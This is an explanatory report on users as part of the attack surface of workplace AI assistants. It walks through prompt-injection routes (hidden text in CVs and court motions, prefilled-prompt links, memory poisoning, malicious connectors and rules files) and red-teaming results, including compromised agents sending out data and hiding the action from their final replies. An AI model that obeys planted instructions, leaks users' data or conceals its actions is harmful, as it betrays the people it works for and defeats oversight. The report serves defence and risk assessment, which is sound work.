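# Users as part of the attack surface of workplace AI: responsibilities, training, monitoring and policy

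## Why ordinary use matters to the security of an AI system

An AI assistant is a product built on a language model, a program that takes in text and produces text in reply. Employees use assistants to summarise mail, search shared files, compare suppliers and write code. Some assistants can also send messages, edit documents or run programs for their users. An agent is an assistant that carries out a series of such steps without a person directing each one. Users are the people who give these systems instructions and material. Most users at work have no security role, but their everyday use affects how secure the system is, because an assistant works with whatever access and text they give it, including text written by strangers.

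In computer security, an attack surface is all the points at which an attacker can influence a system or take something out of it. A security perimeter is the boundary at which an organisation decides what may enter, leave or act. Organisations have mostly left these decisions to machines and specialists, such as firewalls, mail filters and the administrators who assign accounts. An employee who connects an assistant to a mailbox makes the same kind of decision, usually without seeing it as a matter of security.

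### One stream of text

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. It calculates which token is likely to come next, adds one, and repeats the process with the longer sequence. Its context is all the text it processes before producing its next output. In a workplace assistant, the context usually holds the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, the conversation so far, and any pages, messages or files the assistant has fetched. The model receives all of this as one sequence. Other software then processes the model's output and carries out any commands in it, such as sending a message or deleting a file. Text that changes the output can therefore change what the assistant does, no matter who wrote the text.

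David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, gives an example from recruitment. A recruiter's tool gives a model each candidate's CV and instructs it to score whether the CV meets the requirements of a job. One candidate has added hidden text to the CV, telling the model to disregard its earlier instructions and put the candidate through to interview. The model reads the recruiter's criteria and the hidden text in the same sequence, and it has no built-in way to separate the recruiter's instructions from the content it is meant to score. The recruiter is exposed to this attack just by opening CVs, which is an ordinary part of the job.

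Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow instructions that the system's owner or user did not intend. In direct prompt injection, the user types the instructions. In indirect prompt injection, the model reads them in a page, message or file, as with the CV, and the attacker needs no access to the AI system. Untrusted content is any material in the context whose writer has no authority to instruct the assistant. This includes customer emails and public web pages, even from reputable sources.

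A jailbreak is an attempt to make a model give help that its developer meant it to refuse. In July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI measured what an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from each of four leading models. Two resisted, and jailbreaking each of the other two cost under $300, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). The user is normally the attacker in a jailbreak but the victim in an indirect injection, where the user has often also given the model the hostile text.

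### Why there is no complete fix

Web developers have faced a similar-looking problem, SQL injection, since the late 1990s. SQL is a language programs use to query databases. An attacker types a fragment of SQL into an ordinary field on a web page, a carelessly written program pastes it into its own query, and the database runs it. The remedy is the parameterised query, in which the program sends the database a query with blanks and supplies the values separately, so the database can never interpret a value as a command. SQL injection peaked around 2010, and better defaults made it rare after a decade of breaches.

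Language models have no equivalent of the placeholder that keeps data separate from commands in a database query. To defend against prompt injection, developers can train a model to give priority to its legitimate instructions, mark outside material as data, or scan that material for suspicious passages. David C objects that all these methods try to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that has none. They usefully lower the odds of a successful attack, but filtering for known phrases does little because an attacker can reword an instruction endlessly. David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix like the one for SQL injection, and warns buyers against any product whose vendor claims to stop prompt injection.

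The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) argues in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* that preventing prompt injection is impossible in the general case, though blocking it in specific cases is getting much better. The NCSC argument is narrower because it concerns only current models, which read one undivided sequence, and leaves open what a future design might do.

David C prefers to treat prompt injection as a case of the confused deputy, a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using its own on their behalf. Developers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but a language model is "inherently confusable", so conventional software outside the model has to limit what the assistant can do after it reads something hostile. This follows the rule of least privilege, that a person or program should have only the access its task needs. David C cites a strict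 version from an exchange between Baibhav Bista and Simon Willison, a software developer who writes often about prompt injection. When a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's, so an assistant reading mail from strangers would have no more power than a stranger. Without such limits, the organisation should assume that a successful injection is as bad as giving the attacker the assistant's tools directly. If it cannot tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong choice for the job.

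### Two jobs that fall to users

Users partly determine how much an assistant can do after reading hostile content. They bring outside material, such as a customer's attachment, inside the security perimeter and send internal material, such as a contract or a price list, outside it. They also grant the assistant access to a mailbox or a shared drive, and they answer permission prompts, where they approve or refuse an action before the agent takes it.

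OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) describes a user who asks an agent to answer the mail that came in overnight. One message is from an attacker, and its text misleads the agent into finding the user's bank statements and sending them off. The user had a good reason to give the agent access to the mailbox, but the breadth of the request helped the attacker, since a vague instruction leaves more room for hidden text to steer the agent. OpenAI therefore advises users to give an agent only the data and logins the task needs, to make specific requests, and to check each confirmation carefully before agreeing.

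That last piece of advice may be too demanding. Users of the coding agent Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) by Anthropic, the agent's developer. A user who looks only at the finished answer may also see no sign of an attack, because the attacker can try to keep every trace out of it.

### How often attacks succeed

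A three-week public competition challenged people to make AI agents take harmful actions and conceal them. The security company Gray Swan ran it with backing from AI developers and the UK government's AI Security Institute. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, or about 3% of the time. Each of the 41 scenarios started from a harmless request and let the contestant insert text in one place, such as an email, a web page or a code file. To succeed in most scenarios, the contestant had to make the agent take a specified harmful action and keep any sign of it out of its final reply. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to check for urgent mail. The compromised agent marks a message about a contract deadline as read and omits it from an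 otherwise normal summary.

Attack success rates ran from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Contestants beat every model at least once, and they beat Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the final results. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), puts first the point that no model went unbeaten. The concealment rule lowers the success rates. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in roughly 16% of attempts, but only about half of those also passed the test on the final reply. Other conditions helped the contestants. They could read the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their rates as an upper bound for attacks of this kind, not as a forecast of what happens in an office.

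Attacks succeeded more often in longer jobs. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models as agents on 40 tasks, such as debugging, managing files and deploying software, which they worked through one typed command at a time in an isolated environment. The researchers planted 56 kinds of malicious instruction in places like file names, configuration files and program output, for example to steal credentials or create administrator accounts. Of the 41,824 attack runs, 26,220 had no defence. In those runs, attacks succeeded 19.6% of the time on average across the models, ranging from 3.2% to 41.9%.

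The lowest rate in that range is misleading because it belongs to Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose runs hit a spending cap and stopped early. Nguyen and colleagues warn against reading it as robustness, and the next lowest rate is 8.4%. The average also includes some old and small models that few firms would now choose. But the result for GPT-5 deserves a manager's attention. Attacks succeeded in 26.3% of its runs, and it completed the user's task in 94.3% of all the runs that contained an attack, so a user who judged the agent by whether the job got done would usually have been satisfied. GPT-5 often carried out the planted instruction as if it were a necessary first step in the task.

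The lowest attack success rates come from a test that Anthropic commissioned from an outside company, Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 scenarios ten times each in July 2026. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode, in which one layer of software scans incoming text for injections and another decides whether each action may proceed. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 5.83% of attempts succeeded when its Codex agent ran with a comparable automatic review, and 19.03% succeeded when it had full access. With auto mode off, the average success rate against the Claude models was still only 0.09%, so most of their resistance in this test seems to have come from the models themselves.

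The vendor of the winning product paid for this test. Trajectory Labs used its own browser connection, without the protections that both companies build into theirs. The attacks had been tuned on an older Claude model, and OpenAI updated its reviewer shortly before Anthropic published. Even if the 720 attempts had been independent, zero successes would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate of up to about 0.4%. They were not independent, because they included ten runs of the same scenario, so the true rate could be higher. Willison called the reported results "big claims" and wrote that he would love to believe them. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider in simulated office work, though PromptArmor is also a security vendor with an interest of its own.

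### Why the rates differ so much

Each of these figures describes a combination of model, attacker, task and surrounding software, and a change in any of them can move it a long way. Results for a single model show this best. In September 2026 Anthropic published a system card, or safety report, for Claude Fable 5.1 with the following success rates per attempt:

| Setting | Attacks | Without injection safeguards | With safeguards |
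|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark | Fixed set of 1,804 | 0.1% | not reported |
| Operating a computer screen | Program tuned on the test cases | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| Browsing | Developed against an older model | 2.64% | 0% |
| Coding | Program tuned on the test cases | 9.26% | 2.05% |
| Coding | Stronger version of that program | 56.87% | 12.80% |

The attack program in the coding tests trains on the test scenarios beforehand and then gets 200 tries at each one. Anthropic regards this as a stress test, since real attackers seldom know their target so well and risk detection each time they try. Fixed sets of attacks can instead understate the risk, because a model can do well against known attacks and still fail against a new one. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models score too well on the commonly used tests for the results to reveal much, and that OpenAI has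 trained an attack program.

The 56.87% has another cause. When a filter detects content related to hacking, Fable 5.1 passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so the model reading a document is not always the one the firm believes it has bought. Every successful attack in that row came through the older model, and none came from the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

The software around a model also affects whether an attack works. Nguyen and colleagues repeated 456 successful attacks in two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, and only 102 (22%) worked again. On a subset of especially vulnerable tasks, adding explicit warnings about injection to the agent's instructions cut the average attack success rate from 58.2% to 14.3%, although some models then did their legitimate work less well.

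Figures also go out of date quickly. In February 2026, as VentureBeat reported, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in a coding test, but 17.8% of single attempts succeeded when it operated a graphical interface. By September, Fable 5.1 was weakest in coding. Schneier's July post quotes a 2.0% chance that an attacker would beat Opus 5 within 15 attempts on the Gray Swan benchmark. Anthropic's September figure for the same model is 4.8%, after nine scenarios and 670 attacks were added and with the hand-over to older models switched on. CAISI suggests that comparative tests can help buyers choose between models. This is reasonable, since the models' ranking stayed fairly stable throughout the competition. Nguyen and colleagues caution that a ranking in one agent's software may not hold in another's.

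### What a low rate means for a firm of 1,000

A hypothetical firm has 1,000 staff, each with an assistant connected to mail, shared files and the web. The assistant can read whatever its user can read, and can send mail and change files in the user's name. If each assistant takes in 20 items a day from outside the firm, counting messages, attachments and web pages, the total is 20,000 items a day, or five million over a year of 250 working days.

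If one item in 100,000 carries a competent injection, the firm faces 50 attacks a year. It should expect one success in twenty years if 0.1% of attacks succeed, about three a year if 5.83% do, and about ten a year if 19.6% do. The share of hostile items is a guess, and the expected number of successes depends on it as much as on the success rate. OpenAI wrote in November 2025 that it had not yet seen attackers use the technique on a large scale, but expected them to put serious effort into it.

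Attackers can easily make many attempts. The Fable 5.1 system card points out that an attacker doesn't need to pick a victim, because the same email can go to a thousand inboxes. If one message reaches all 1,000 assistants at the firm, and the attack succeeds against each independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)^1000. For *p* = 0.1%, that is 63%. For 0.5%, the best result in the competition, it is above 99%. Varying the message also helps. On the Gray Swan benchmark, an attacker's chance of success against Opus 5 rises from 0.4% with one attempt to 3.6% with ten.

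That formula assumes that each attempt succeeds or fails independently, which is doubtful because all 1,000 assistants run the same model on the same text. When Dziemian and colleagues repeated successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. A per-attempt rate of 0.1% might therefore mean that one message in 500 works, and that it works on about half of the assistants that read it. The average is still one success per mailing, but the chance that any given mailing does harm drops from 63% to 0.2%. The firm would notice nothing through hundreds of mailings, then lose control of some 500 assistants at once.

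## Tracing how everyday actions let an attack in

Most indirect injections reach a workplace assistant because a user did something ordinary, such as opening an attachment or clicking a link. If the assistant reads new mail automatically, the user let the injection in by connecting the mailbox. To trace these routes, a security team can list each kind of text that can enter the assistant's context, then ask who could have written it and what the user did to bring it in. The team then asks what the assistant could do with its access, and what the user would see on screen while it acted.

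### Asking about an outside page, message or file

The simplest route begins when a user attaches a file, opens a page or selects an email and asks for a summary. As with the recruiter's CV, the model reads the whole item, including any text the user cannot see, such as white letters on a white background. An injection in the item may slant the summary, or trigger an action if the assistant can also use mail and files.

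Matthew Elliott, who was representing himself in a Connecticut court, put such text into a motion in July 2026. The judge's order, quoted in Techdirt's *prompt injection* archive, describes tiny white type directing any AI model that reviewed the motion to agree with it. 404 Media reported that the judge became suspicious because the filing had more white space than Elliott's others. OECD's *Plaintiff Sanctioned for Attempted AI Prompt Injection in Connecticut Court* (2026) reports that the attempt changed no ruling because the court does not use AI. But if an opposing lawyer had asked an AI assistant to summarise the motion, the extra white space would have been the only warning.

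Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, measured how often public web pages contain injections. They searched for nearly 4,000 phrases typical of injections in 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of a public web archive from October 2025. After reviewing the matches to remove tutorials and news articles, they confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. Searches of two indexes of internet servers brought the total to 15,387.

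Few of these injections would seriously harm a user. The largest group, 8,894 injections, is meant to make AI systems produce garbage. Thousands more forbid AI systems to reuse the page's content or are meant to make bots reveal themselves. About 1,500 promote a product, a source or a job candidate, and only 13 are meant to extract secrets. In the web archive, site operators placed about four-fifths of the injections on their own sites, and less than 2% came from visitors' comments.

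Google scanned several versions of the same archive and in April 2026 described a similar mix of pranks, promotion, attempts to keep bots away, and a few crude attempts at theft or damage. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google did not publish the starting number.

Reading pages more carefully would hardly have helped. When Khodayari and colleagues loaded the pages in a browser, people could have seen only 236 of the 15,387 injections. About 87% were invisible, and most of the rest had disappeared since the archive copied the page. About 70% were in places that browsers never display, such as comments in the page's code or HTTP headers, the technical details a server sends with a page. An assistant that works only from a page's extracted text would not receive many of these either.

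Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 of the injections on 13 models, presenting each page in four formats and asking for a summary. The models followed the injection in 81 of the 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. The rate was 3.9% when the model received plain text and 1.1% when it received the page's code, which contains clues that a passage is hidden. Small models did worst, at 8.0% on plain text, while the closed commercial models followed an injection in only 5 of 800 runs. The closed models also pointed out the injection in about a quarter of their runs, so a user would sometimes have had a warning. In six of the 5,200 runs, a model pointed out the injection but still followed it.

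This experiment gave the models no tools, so it measured bad summaries, not stolen files. The search would also have missed injections in unusual wording, on pages behind a login, or on sites that show them only to AI agents. Its results still help refine the estimate for the hypothetical firm of 1,000 staff. If all five million outside items its assistants read each year were web pages like those in the archive, about 40 would contain an injection of any kind, and almost none would be designed to steal the firm's data. If the firm faces 50 competent attacks a year, most must come through email and shared files, which a web archive does not cover and which let an attacker choose the recipient.

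### Pasting text and clicking links

Users also paste text from elsewhere into the conversation, such as a paragraph from a report or a prompt that a stranger has posted as a useful template. The software usually has no record of which sentences the user wrote, so the model reads the pasted text as part of the user's message. This works against the user, because developers train models to give the user's instructions priority over outside material. In a February 2026 study of attacks on assistants' memory, Microsoft lists pasted prompts as one route for these attacks and advises users to look for words such as "remember" and "from now on".

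Pasting at least gives the user a chance to read everything before sending it, though this is much less realistic for a forty-page contract than for a ten-line template. But pasting as plain text can remove the formatting that would have indicated to a model that a passage was hidden, and the web injections worked best when that formatting was missing.

Clicking a link can have the same effect as pasting in a prompt. Most major assistants accept web addresses that contain a prompt, so a click opens the assistant with the prompt already filled in. The assistant treats the prompt as the user's request, although the link's author wrote it, and some assistants run it immediately.

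The security company Varonis has found this weakness in Microsoft's Copilot assistant repeatedly. Its *Reprompt* (2026) describes an attack on the consumer version in January, in which one click on a genuine Microsoft link was enough to start taking the user's data. In June, *SearchLeak* (2026) extended the method to the version that companies buy. The link made Copilot search the victim's mailbox, calendar and files, and two ordinary web flaws then allowed the results to leak, which could include email messages and the one-time codes that protect other accounts.

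The Next Web reported that the victim of SearchLeak never typed a prompt or a password, and that the link led to a real microsoft.com address. Software that blocks suspicious links was therefore unlikely to stop it, and the usual advice to check where a link leads would have failed too. To spot the attack, a user would have had to read the rest of the address, which contained the prompt. Dor Yardeni of Varonis said in eSecurity Planet's *SearchLeak Flaw Exposed Sensitive Data in Microsoft 365 Copilot* that the attack could reach "everything the user can access".

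Microsoft fixed another flaw of this kind in August, according to the OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026). These are researchers' demonstrations, not known thefts. But after three such flaws in eight months, a firm shouldn't assume that the latest patch has closed this route of attack.

### What an assistant remembers

Many assistants keep notes on their users, such as a preferred format, a current project or a rule to follow, and the software adds these notes to the context of later conversations. Hostile text that gets into the notes once can therefore keep influencing the assistant after the user has closed the page it came from.

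Microsoft's study shows that companies are already trying this. Over 60 days, its security researchers reviewed links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 different prompts meant to plant a promotional note in an assistant's memory. The prompts came from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including finance, health, law and software, and one of the companies sold security products. The links were typically behind a button offering to summarise an article with AI. Clicking the button sent the assistant a single prompt to summarise the article and remember the company as a trusted source. The most aggressive prompts also included complete marketing copy.

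Microsoft found that all 31 senders were ordinary businesses, not hackers or scammers. It traced the practice to freely available tools advertised as a way to raise a website's standing with AI assistants. Staff trained to spot fraud would see few signs of it here, since the company is real and the promised summary appears. A user could have seen the prompt in the link's address by hovering over the button. After the click, the note would be in the assistant's memory settings, where the user can delete it. A security team can also search its mail logs for such links.

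The study counts attempts but doesn't report how many people clicked or how many assistants stored the note. Effects varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases Microsoft could no longer reproduce in Copilot what people had reported earlier. The study also doesn't give the number of links reviewed, so a firm can't convert the 50 prompts into a rate for its own mail.

*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) tested what an attacker could do without any link, controlling only a document that the user asks about. The attack succeeds if the document makes the assistant save a false note about the user, the software retrieves that note in a later conversation, and the assistant acts on it. The false note might be that the user prefers a certain brand, or always wants exported files uploaded to a certain address.

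The results depended heavily on the model and the kind of note. GPT-5.5 saved false notes about preferences and beliefs in 99.8% of trials, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 64.2%. For notes meant to steer later actions, the rates were 91.5% and 6.5%. Almost all the rates were lower when a separate program decided what to save. A saved note about preferences or beliefs reappeared in at least 90% of later conversations on a related subject, but no more than 8% of unrelated ones. When the later request was related, the attack succeeded across all three stages in 41% to 74% of tests of the assistant's answers and 3% to 66% of tests of its actions, depending on the model.

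These rates are for a text that another AI system had refined over many rounds. A simpler published attack succeeded less than 5% of the time on the GPT models. In tests on the live products, Pulipaka and colleagues got ChatGPT and Claude each to save the false note in 24 of 25 cases, but they had chosen attacks that had already worked in the laboratory. Long use of an assistant may offer some protection. *MemoryDojo* (2026) reports that poisoning still works but has less effect when the memory already holds a history of normal conversations, because the assistant may then retrieve genuine notes instead of the false one.

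The user may have forgotten the document a false note came from by the time the note does harm. The later conversation doesn't need to mention the document, and the assistant's answer can look helpfully tailored to the user.

### Installing extensions, skills and connectors

Users can also add functions to an assistant. A skill is a file of instructions for one kind of task. A connector links the assistant to another system, such as a shared drive or a store of program code, often through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol. Both add their publisher's text to the assistant's context, either as the skill's instructions or as descriptions of the connector's tools. An employee who installs an add-on to save time may be letting a stranger add lasting instructions to the assistant.

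Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants*, compared the add-on systems of four coding assistants. GitHub Copilot's marketplace reviewed add-ons before users could install them, but Claude Code, Cursor and OpenAI's Codex had no review. A publisher can also change a tool after the user has approved it, so a careful check at installation may be a poor guide to what the tool does a month later. Malicious add-ons also exist outside the laboratory. Permiso's *CO-PILOT, DISENGAGE AUTOPHISH* mentions one for the agent OpenClaw that posed as a weather app and stole login details.

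Even a legitimate connector can be dangerous, because its login often gives access to far more than the task requires. Maloyan and Namiot describe an attack in which a stranger hides instructions in a bug report on a public software project. When a developer asks an agent to deal with the report, the connector's access token also covers the developer's private projects, so the agent can read them and post their contents publicly. The developer sees no permission prompt, because the settings already allow reading.

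An attack can get in without anyone installing anything. Many coding assistants read a rules file in the project and treat it as trusted configuration, so a developer who downloads and opens a stranger's project also accepts its rules. In tests of 314 malicious rule files, the attacks succeeded 41% to 84% of the time, depending on their purpose. Maloyan and Namiot took these figures from earlier research and ran no experiments of their own. Their paper is also inconsistent, listing 42 attack techniques in one place and 31 in another, so it is more useful as a catalogue of attack routes than as a source of success rates.

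The user can see an add-on's name, its publisher and usually the access it asks for. A skill is a text file that anyone can open and read. The user has much less to notice when either one changes later, or when a fault report with hidden text arrives through a trustworthy connector.

### Instructions that authorise whatever a document says

If a user tells an agent to read a supplier's letter and follow the instructions in it, an attacker who plants instructions there doesn't need to override the user's request, because the request already covers them. OpenAI's advice to make specific requests is aimed at this problem.

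Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, varied the email and the user's instruction separately. They created 4,200 pairs of business emails for an assistant that could send mail, with the emails in each pair differing by a single clause. One email claimed permission that the user had never given, for example that company policy had already authorised the assistant to send acknowledgements. The other said only that an automatic reply would be fine. The assistant received each email with either a narrow instruction, such as to summarise what was pending, or a broader one, such as to review the mail and confirm receipt of contracts. The table shows how often it sent a reply.

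| User's instruction | Clause in the email | Llama 3.3 70B | SecAlign 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Neutral | 49.8% | 85.1% |
| Narrow | Claims authority | 54.0% | 88.2% |
| Broad | Neutral | 97.3% | 99.7% |
| Broad | Claims authority | 97.7% | 99.8% |

The assistant should never have sent anything under the narrow instruction, but should nearly always have done so under the broad one. The breadth of the instruction changed how often Llama sent something by more than 40 percentage points, while the false claim of authority changed it by about four at most. SecAlign, a version of Llama with extra training against prompt injection, overstepped the narrow instruction even more often than Llama did. Two filters designed to detect injections were not much better than chance at telling the emails apart, because a false claim of approval reads like normal office mail.

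The user had asked for the replies sent under the broad instruction, so the high rates there do not represent successful attacks. They show that little prevents an email from triggering an action once the user has authorised that kind of action. The low obedience to the narrow instruction is partly due to the use of old models. In a sample of 150 scenarios with a narrow instruction, Claude Sonnet 4.6 replied to under 1% of the original emails.

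However, a persistent attacker could usually get Sonnet to reply. A second model, which knew the assistant's standing instructions, rewrote the emails for up to 15 rounds in each of three separate attempts, and the assistant then sent a reply in 96.7% of scenarios. The most common trick was to forge an earlier message from the user and quote it in the email. The same emails, unchanged, worked on GPT-5.4 in 63.3% of cases.

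Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that this is a dilemma, not just a defect in today's models. Suppose an agent reads in an email that the head of department has approved a refund, and it cannot check. A true claim and a false one look identical, so the agent must treat them alike. If it acts on such claims, some attacks will succeed, and if it refuses, it will block some legitimate refunds. The argument applies only to claims the agent cannot verify, so it does not cover an agent that can look up the approval or ask the user.

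Users can still help with little effort by stating a limit. In 100 further scenarios with no attacker, a colleague's message combined a task the user had authorised with an unauthorised request to write to someone outside the organisation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote to the outsider in 6% of scenarios, GPT-5.4 in 34% and GPT-5.2 in 65%. When the user's instruction added that outside messages needed sign-off, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two. Because these scenarios had no attacker, they can't show whether such an instruction would hold against forged approvals.

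### When the assistant passes the attack to its user

A firm might respond by letting assistants read but not act, but an assistant could still give its user a false recommendation or an unsafe request, and the user could act on it. In a hypothetical case from Microsoft's study, a finance chief clicks a summary button that plants a note favouring one cloud supplier. Weeks later, the finance chief asks the assistant to compare suppliers. The assistant recommends the favoured one in a detailed analysis, and the company signs a contract worth millions. No software broke a rule, and the only action taken was within the finance chief's authority.

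In early 2026, Permiso documented a working attack through Microsoft Copilot. Its researchers sent a normal-looking email that ended with instructions for Copilot, which an attacker could make invisible to the recipient. When the recipient asked for a summary, Copilot wrote one and added to it what looked like a Microsoft security alert, which warned of an unknown device and included a link. In some tests, Copilot also looked up recent messages in Teams, Microsoft's workplace chat program, and put their content in the link. If the user had clicked it, that content would have gone to the attacker without Copilot sending anything itself.

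The result depended on where the user asked. Outlook's summary button sometimes refused to process the email, and the Copilot panel beside the message was usually even more cautious, but Copilot in Teams tended to comply. Few users would expect the same assistant to be safer in one window than in another. Microsoft reproduced the problem within a week of the January 23 report and finished fixing it on March 11. GCVE's public vulnerability record (2026) listed no known exploitation when officials assessed it on March 16.

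*Researchers Uncover New Phishing Risk Hidden Inside Microsoft Copilot* (Underhill, 2026) reports that Andi Ahmeti, who discovered the flaw, was struck most by how much more convincing the false alert became inside the assistant's own window. People have had years of practice at distrusting email but very little at distrusting summaries of it. The effect is plausible, but it is a researcher's impression, and Permiso reports no test with users. It still suggests that users should trust an alert or login request in a summary of outside material no more than the material itself, and should check it through another channel.

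### The routes at the example firm

Suppose a purchasing manager at the 1,000-person firm is using an assistant to compare suppliers. An injected instruction can use the manager's own access whether it arrives through a summary, pasted text or a link. The three routes differ mainly in what the manager has a chance to see. The worst results below assume that the injection works and that no software outside the model blocks the action.

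| Route | Access reached | Worst result | Could the manager notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for a summary of a supplier's brochure | All the manager's mail and files, with the power to send and edit | The assistant mails rival bids to the supplier and leaves this out of the summary | Hardly, if the text is hidden; perhaps later, in the sent mail |
| Pasting a prompt template from a forum | The same | The same, apparently at the manager's own request | Yes, by reading the whole template before sending it |
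| Clicking a link that fills in a prompt | The same | Mail, files and login codes leave the firm after one click | Only by reading the full address, since the domain may be genuine |
| Using an assistant with a false note in its memory | Later conversations on related subjects, with the same access | The firm signs a contract on slanted advice, or exported files go to an outsider | Not in the later conversation; yes, in the memory settings |
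| Installing a connector to a supplier database | The same, plus every system that the connector can log in to | A stranger gains lasting access to those systems | Partly, at installation; a later change may show no sign |
| Telling the assistant to do whatever suppliers ask | Every action that the instruction covers | The assistant accepts a false change of bank details | Usually only afterwards, in the sent mail or the changed file |
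| Trusting an alert or recommendation in the assistant's answer | Whatever the manager can do in person, including payments that the assistant cannot make | The manager types a password into a false login page or pays a fraudster | Only by checking the claim outside the assistant |

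## Data that staff give away and deliberate misuse

The attacks described so far all depend on text planted by someone other than the user. An assistant can do just as much damage when its context contains nothing hostile. A user may give it data that should have stayed inside the firm, or ask it to do something the user has no right to do. Defences against prompt injection don't help in either case, because the assistant is doing what its user asked.

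### Where the text goes

When an employee pastes a contract into a chatbot, the text goes to the supplier's servers, where the model processes it and the supplier usually stores the conversation. The supplier could later use the stored conversation to train a new model, but the current model doesn't learn from the contract as it processes it. The kind of account the employee used largely determines what the supplier may do with the text.

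A personal account, even a paid one, normally falls under the supplier's consumer terms, which commonly allow training on conversations unless the user opts out. The employee also controls the history and keeps it after leaving the firm. A free tool from a little-known company may run on another company's model, so at least two companies receive the text, under terms nobody at the firm has read. A company licence usually rules out training on the firm's data by default, and it often lets an administrator set how long the supplier keeps conversations and close the accounts of people who leave. Suppliers' terms differ and change, so a firm has to check the contract for the exact product it buys.

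For most documents, storage of the conversation is probably a larger risk than its use in model training, which gets most of the attention. A model is unlikely to reproduce one particular price list from its training data, but anyone who steals the employee's password can read the stored conversation in full. The supplier's staff may read some conversations when they investigate abuse, and a court may order the supplier to hand conversations over. Emerging Europe's *Policy without control* (2026) notes that prompts and outputs can count as evidence in a lawsuit, and that a firm can't preserve records in a system it doesn't know about.

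A company licence does not protect data from colleagues. An assistant that searches shared files may turn up a salary spreadsheet that someone saved in the wrong folder years ago and nobody had noticed since. An employee who shares a link to an assistant conversation may also share the documents pasted into it.

Staff can give away data without pasting anything, because AI browser extensions often collect the pages a user visits, which can include the firm's internal sites. According to Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), more than 15% of users in the average company have unauthorised AI extensions.

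In the best-known early case of disclosure, Samsung learned in 2023 that some of its staff had put confidential program code into a public chatbot, so it banned staff from using generative AI (Canale and Soulis, 2026, *Detecting Shadow AI*).

### How common it is

Shadow AI is the use of AI tools for work without the employer's approval or knowledge. Figures on it come from surveys, security software and studies of breaches, which measure different things. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) at the University of Melbourne worked with the accounting firm KPMG on *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, a survey that asked people what they do. Verizon, a telecoms company, took its shadow AI figures from software on work computers. IBM (2026) sponsored and analysed a study in which the Ponemon Institute interviewed people at organisations that had suffered a breach.

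| Source | How it obtained the figures | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| Gillespie and colleagues | Online survey of over 48,000 people in 47 countries, including 32,000 workers, November 2024 to January 2025 | 58% of employees used AI at work; 44% admitted using it against their employer's policies; 61% had avoided revealing their use |
| Verizon | Records from software on corporate devices, 2025 | 45% of employees used AI at least once every 15 days, up from 15%; 67% of users had non-corporate accounts |
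| IBM | 3,558 interviews about breaches at 602 organisations, March 2025 to February 2026 | Shadow AI incidents rose to 43%, from 20% a year earlier; breaches involving shadow AI cost $5.39 million on average |

The survey relies on what people admit, and some will have kept quiet about behaviour that could get them into trouble. But a breach of policy is not necessarily a leak, since an employee might use a forbidden tool only to translate a public web page. Canale and Soulis also cite the survey's finding that 70% used free public tools and 42% used tools from their employer. These add up to more than 100%, so some people must use both, and an approved tool does not always replace the unapproved one.

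Verizon is known for analysing confirmed breaches, and this edition covers more than 22,000, but its shadow AI figures are not counts of breaches. Some come from data loss prevention software, which flags or blocks sensitive data leaving a company. The 45% includes employees whose employers had authorised their use of AI, but Verizon's press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), presents it as the share using unapproved tools.

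The 67%, down slightly from 72% the year before, is closer to what a security team needs to know. If both shares held at the hypothetical firm of 1,000, about 450 employees would use AI regularly, about 300 of them through accounts the firm does not control. Some of the 300 might have permission. The true number could be higher, because software on work computers can't record what employees do on their own phones.

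In Verizon's data, source code was by far the most common type of data in 858,440 flagged transfers by employees to AI tools, followed by images and structured data such as tables. Research and technical documents appeared in 3.2% of policy violations. Shadow AI is now the third most common non-malicious insider action in this data, and its share has quadrupled in a year. A flagged transfer shows that data was being sent to an outside service, but not that anyone there misused it.

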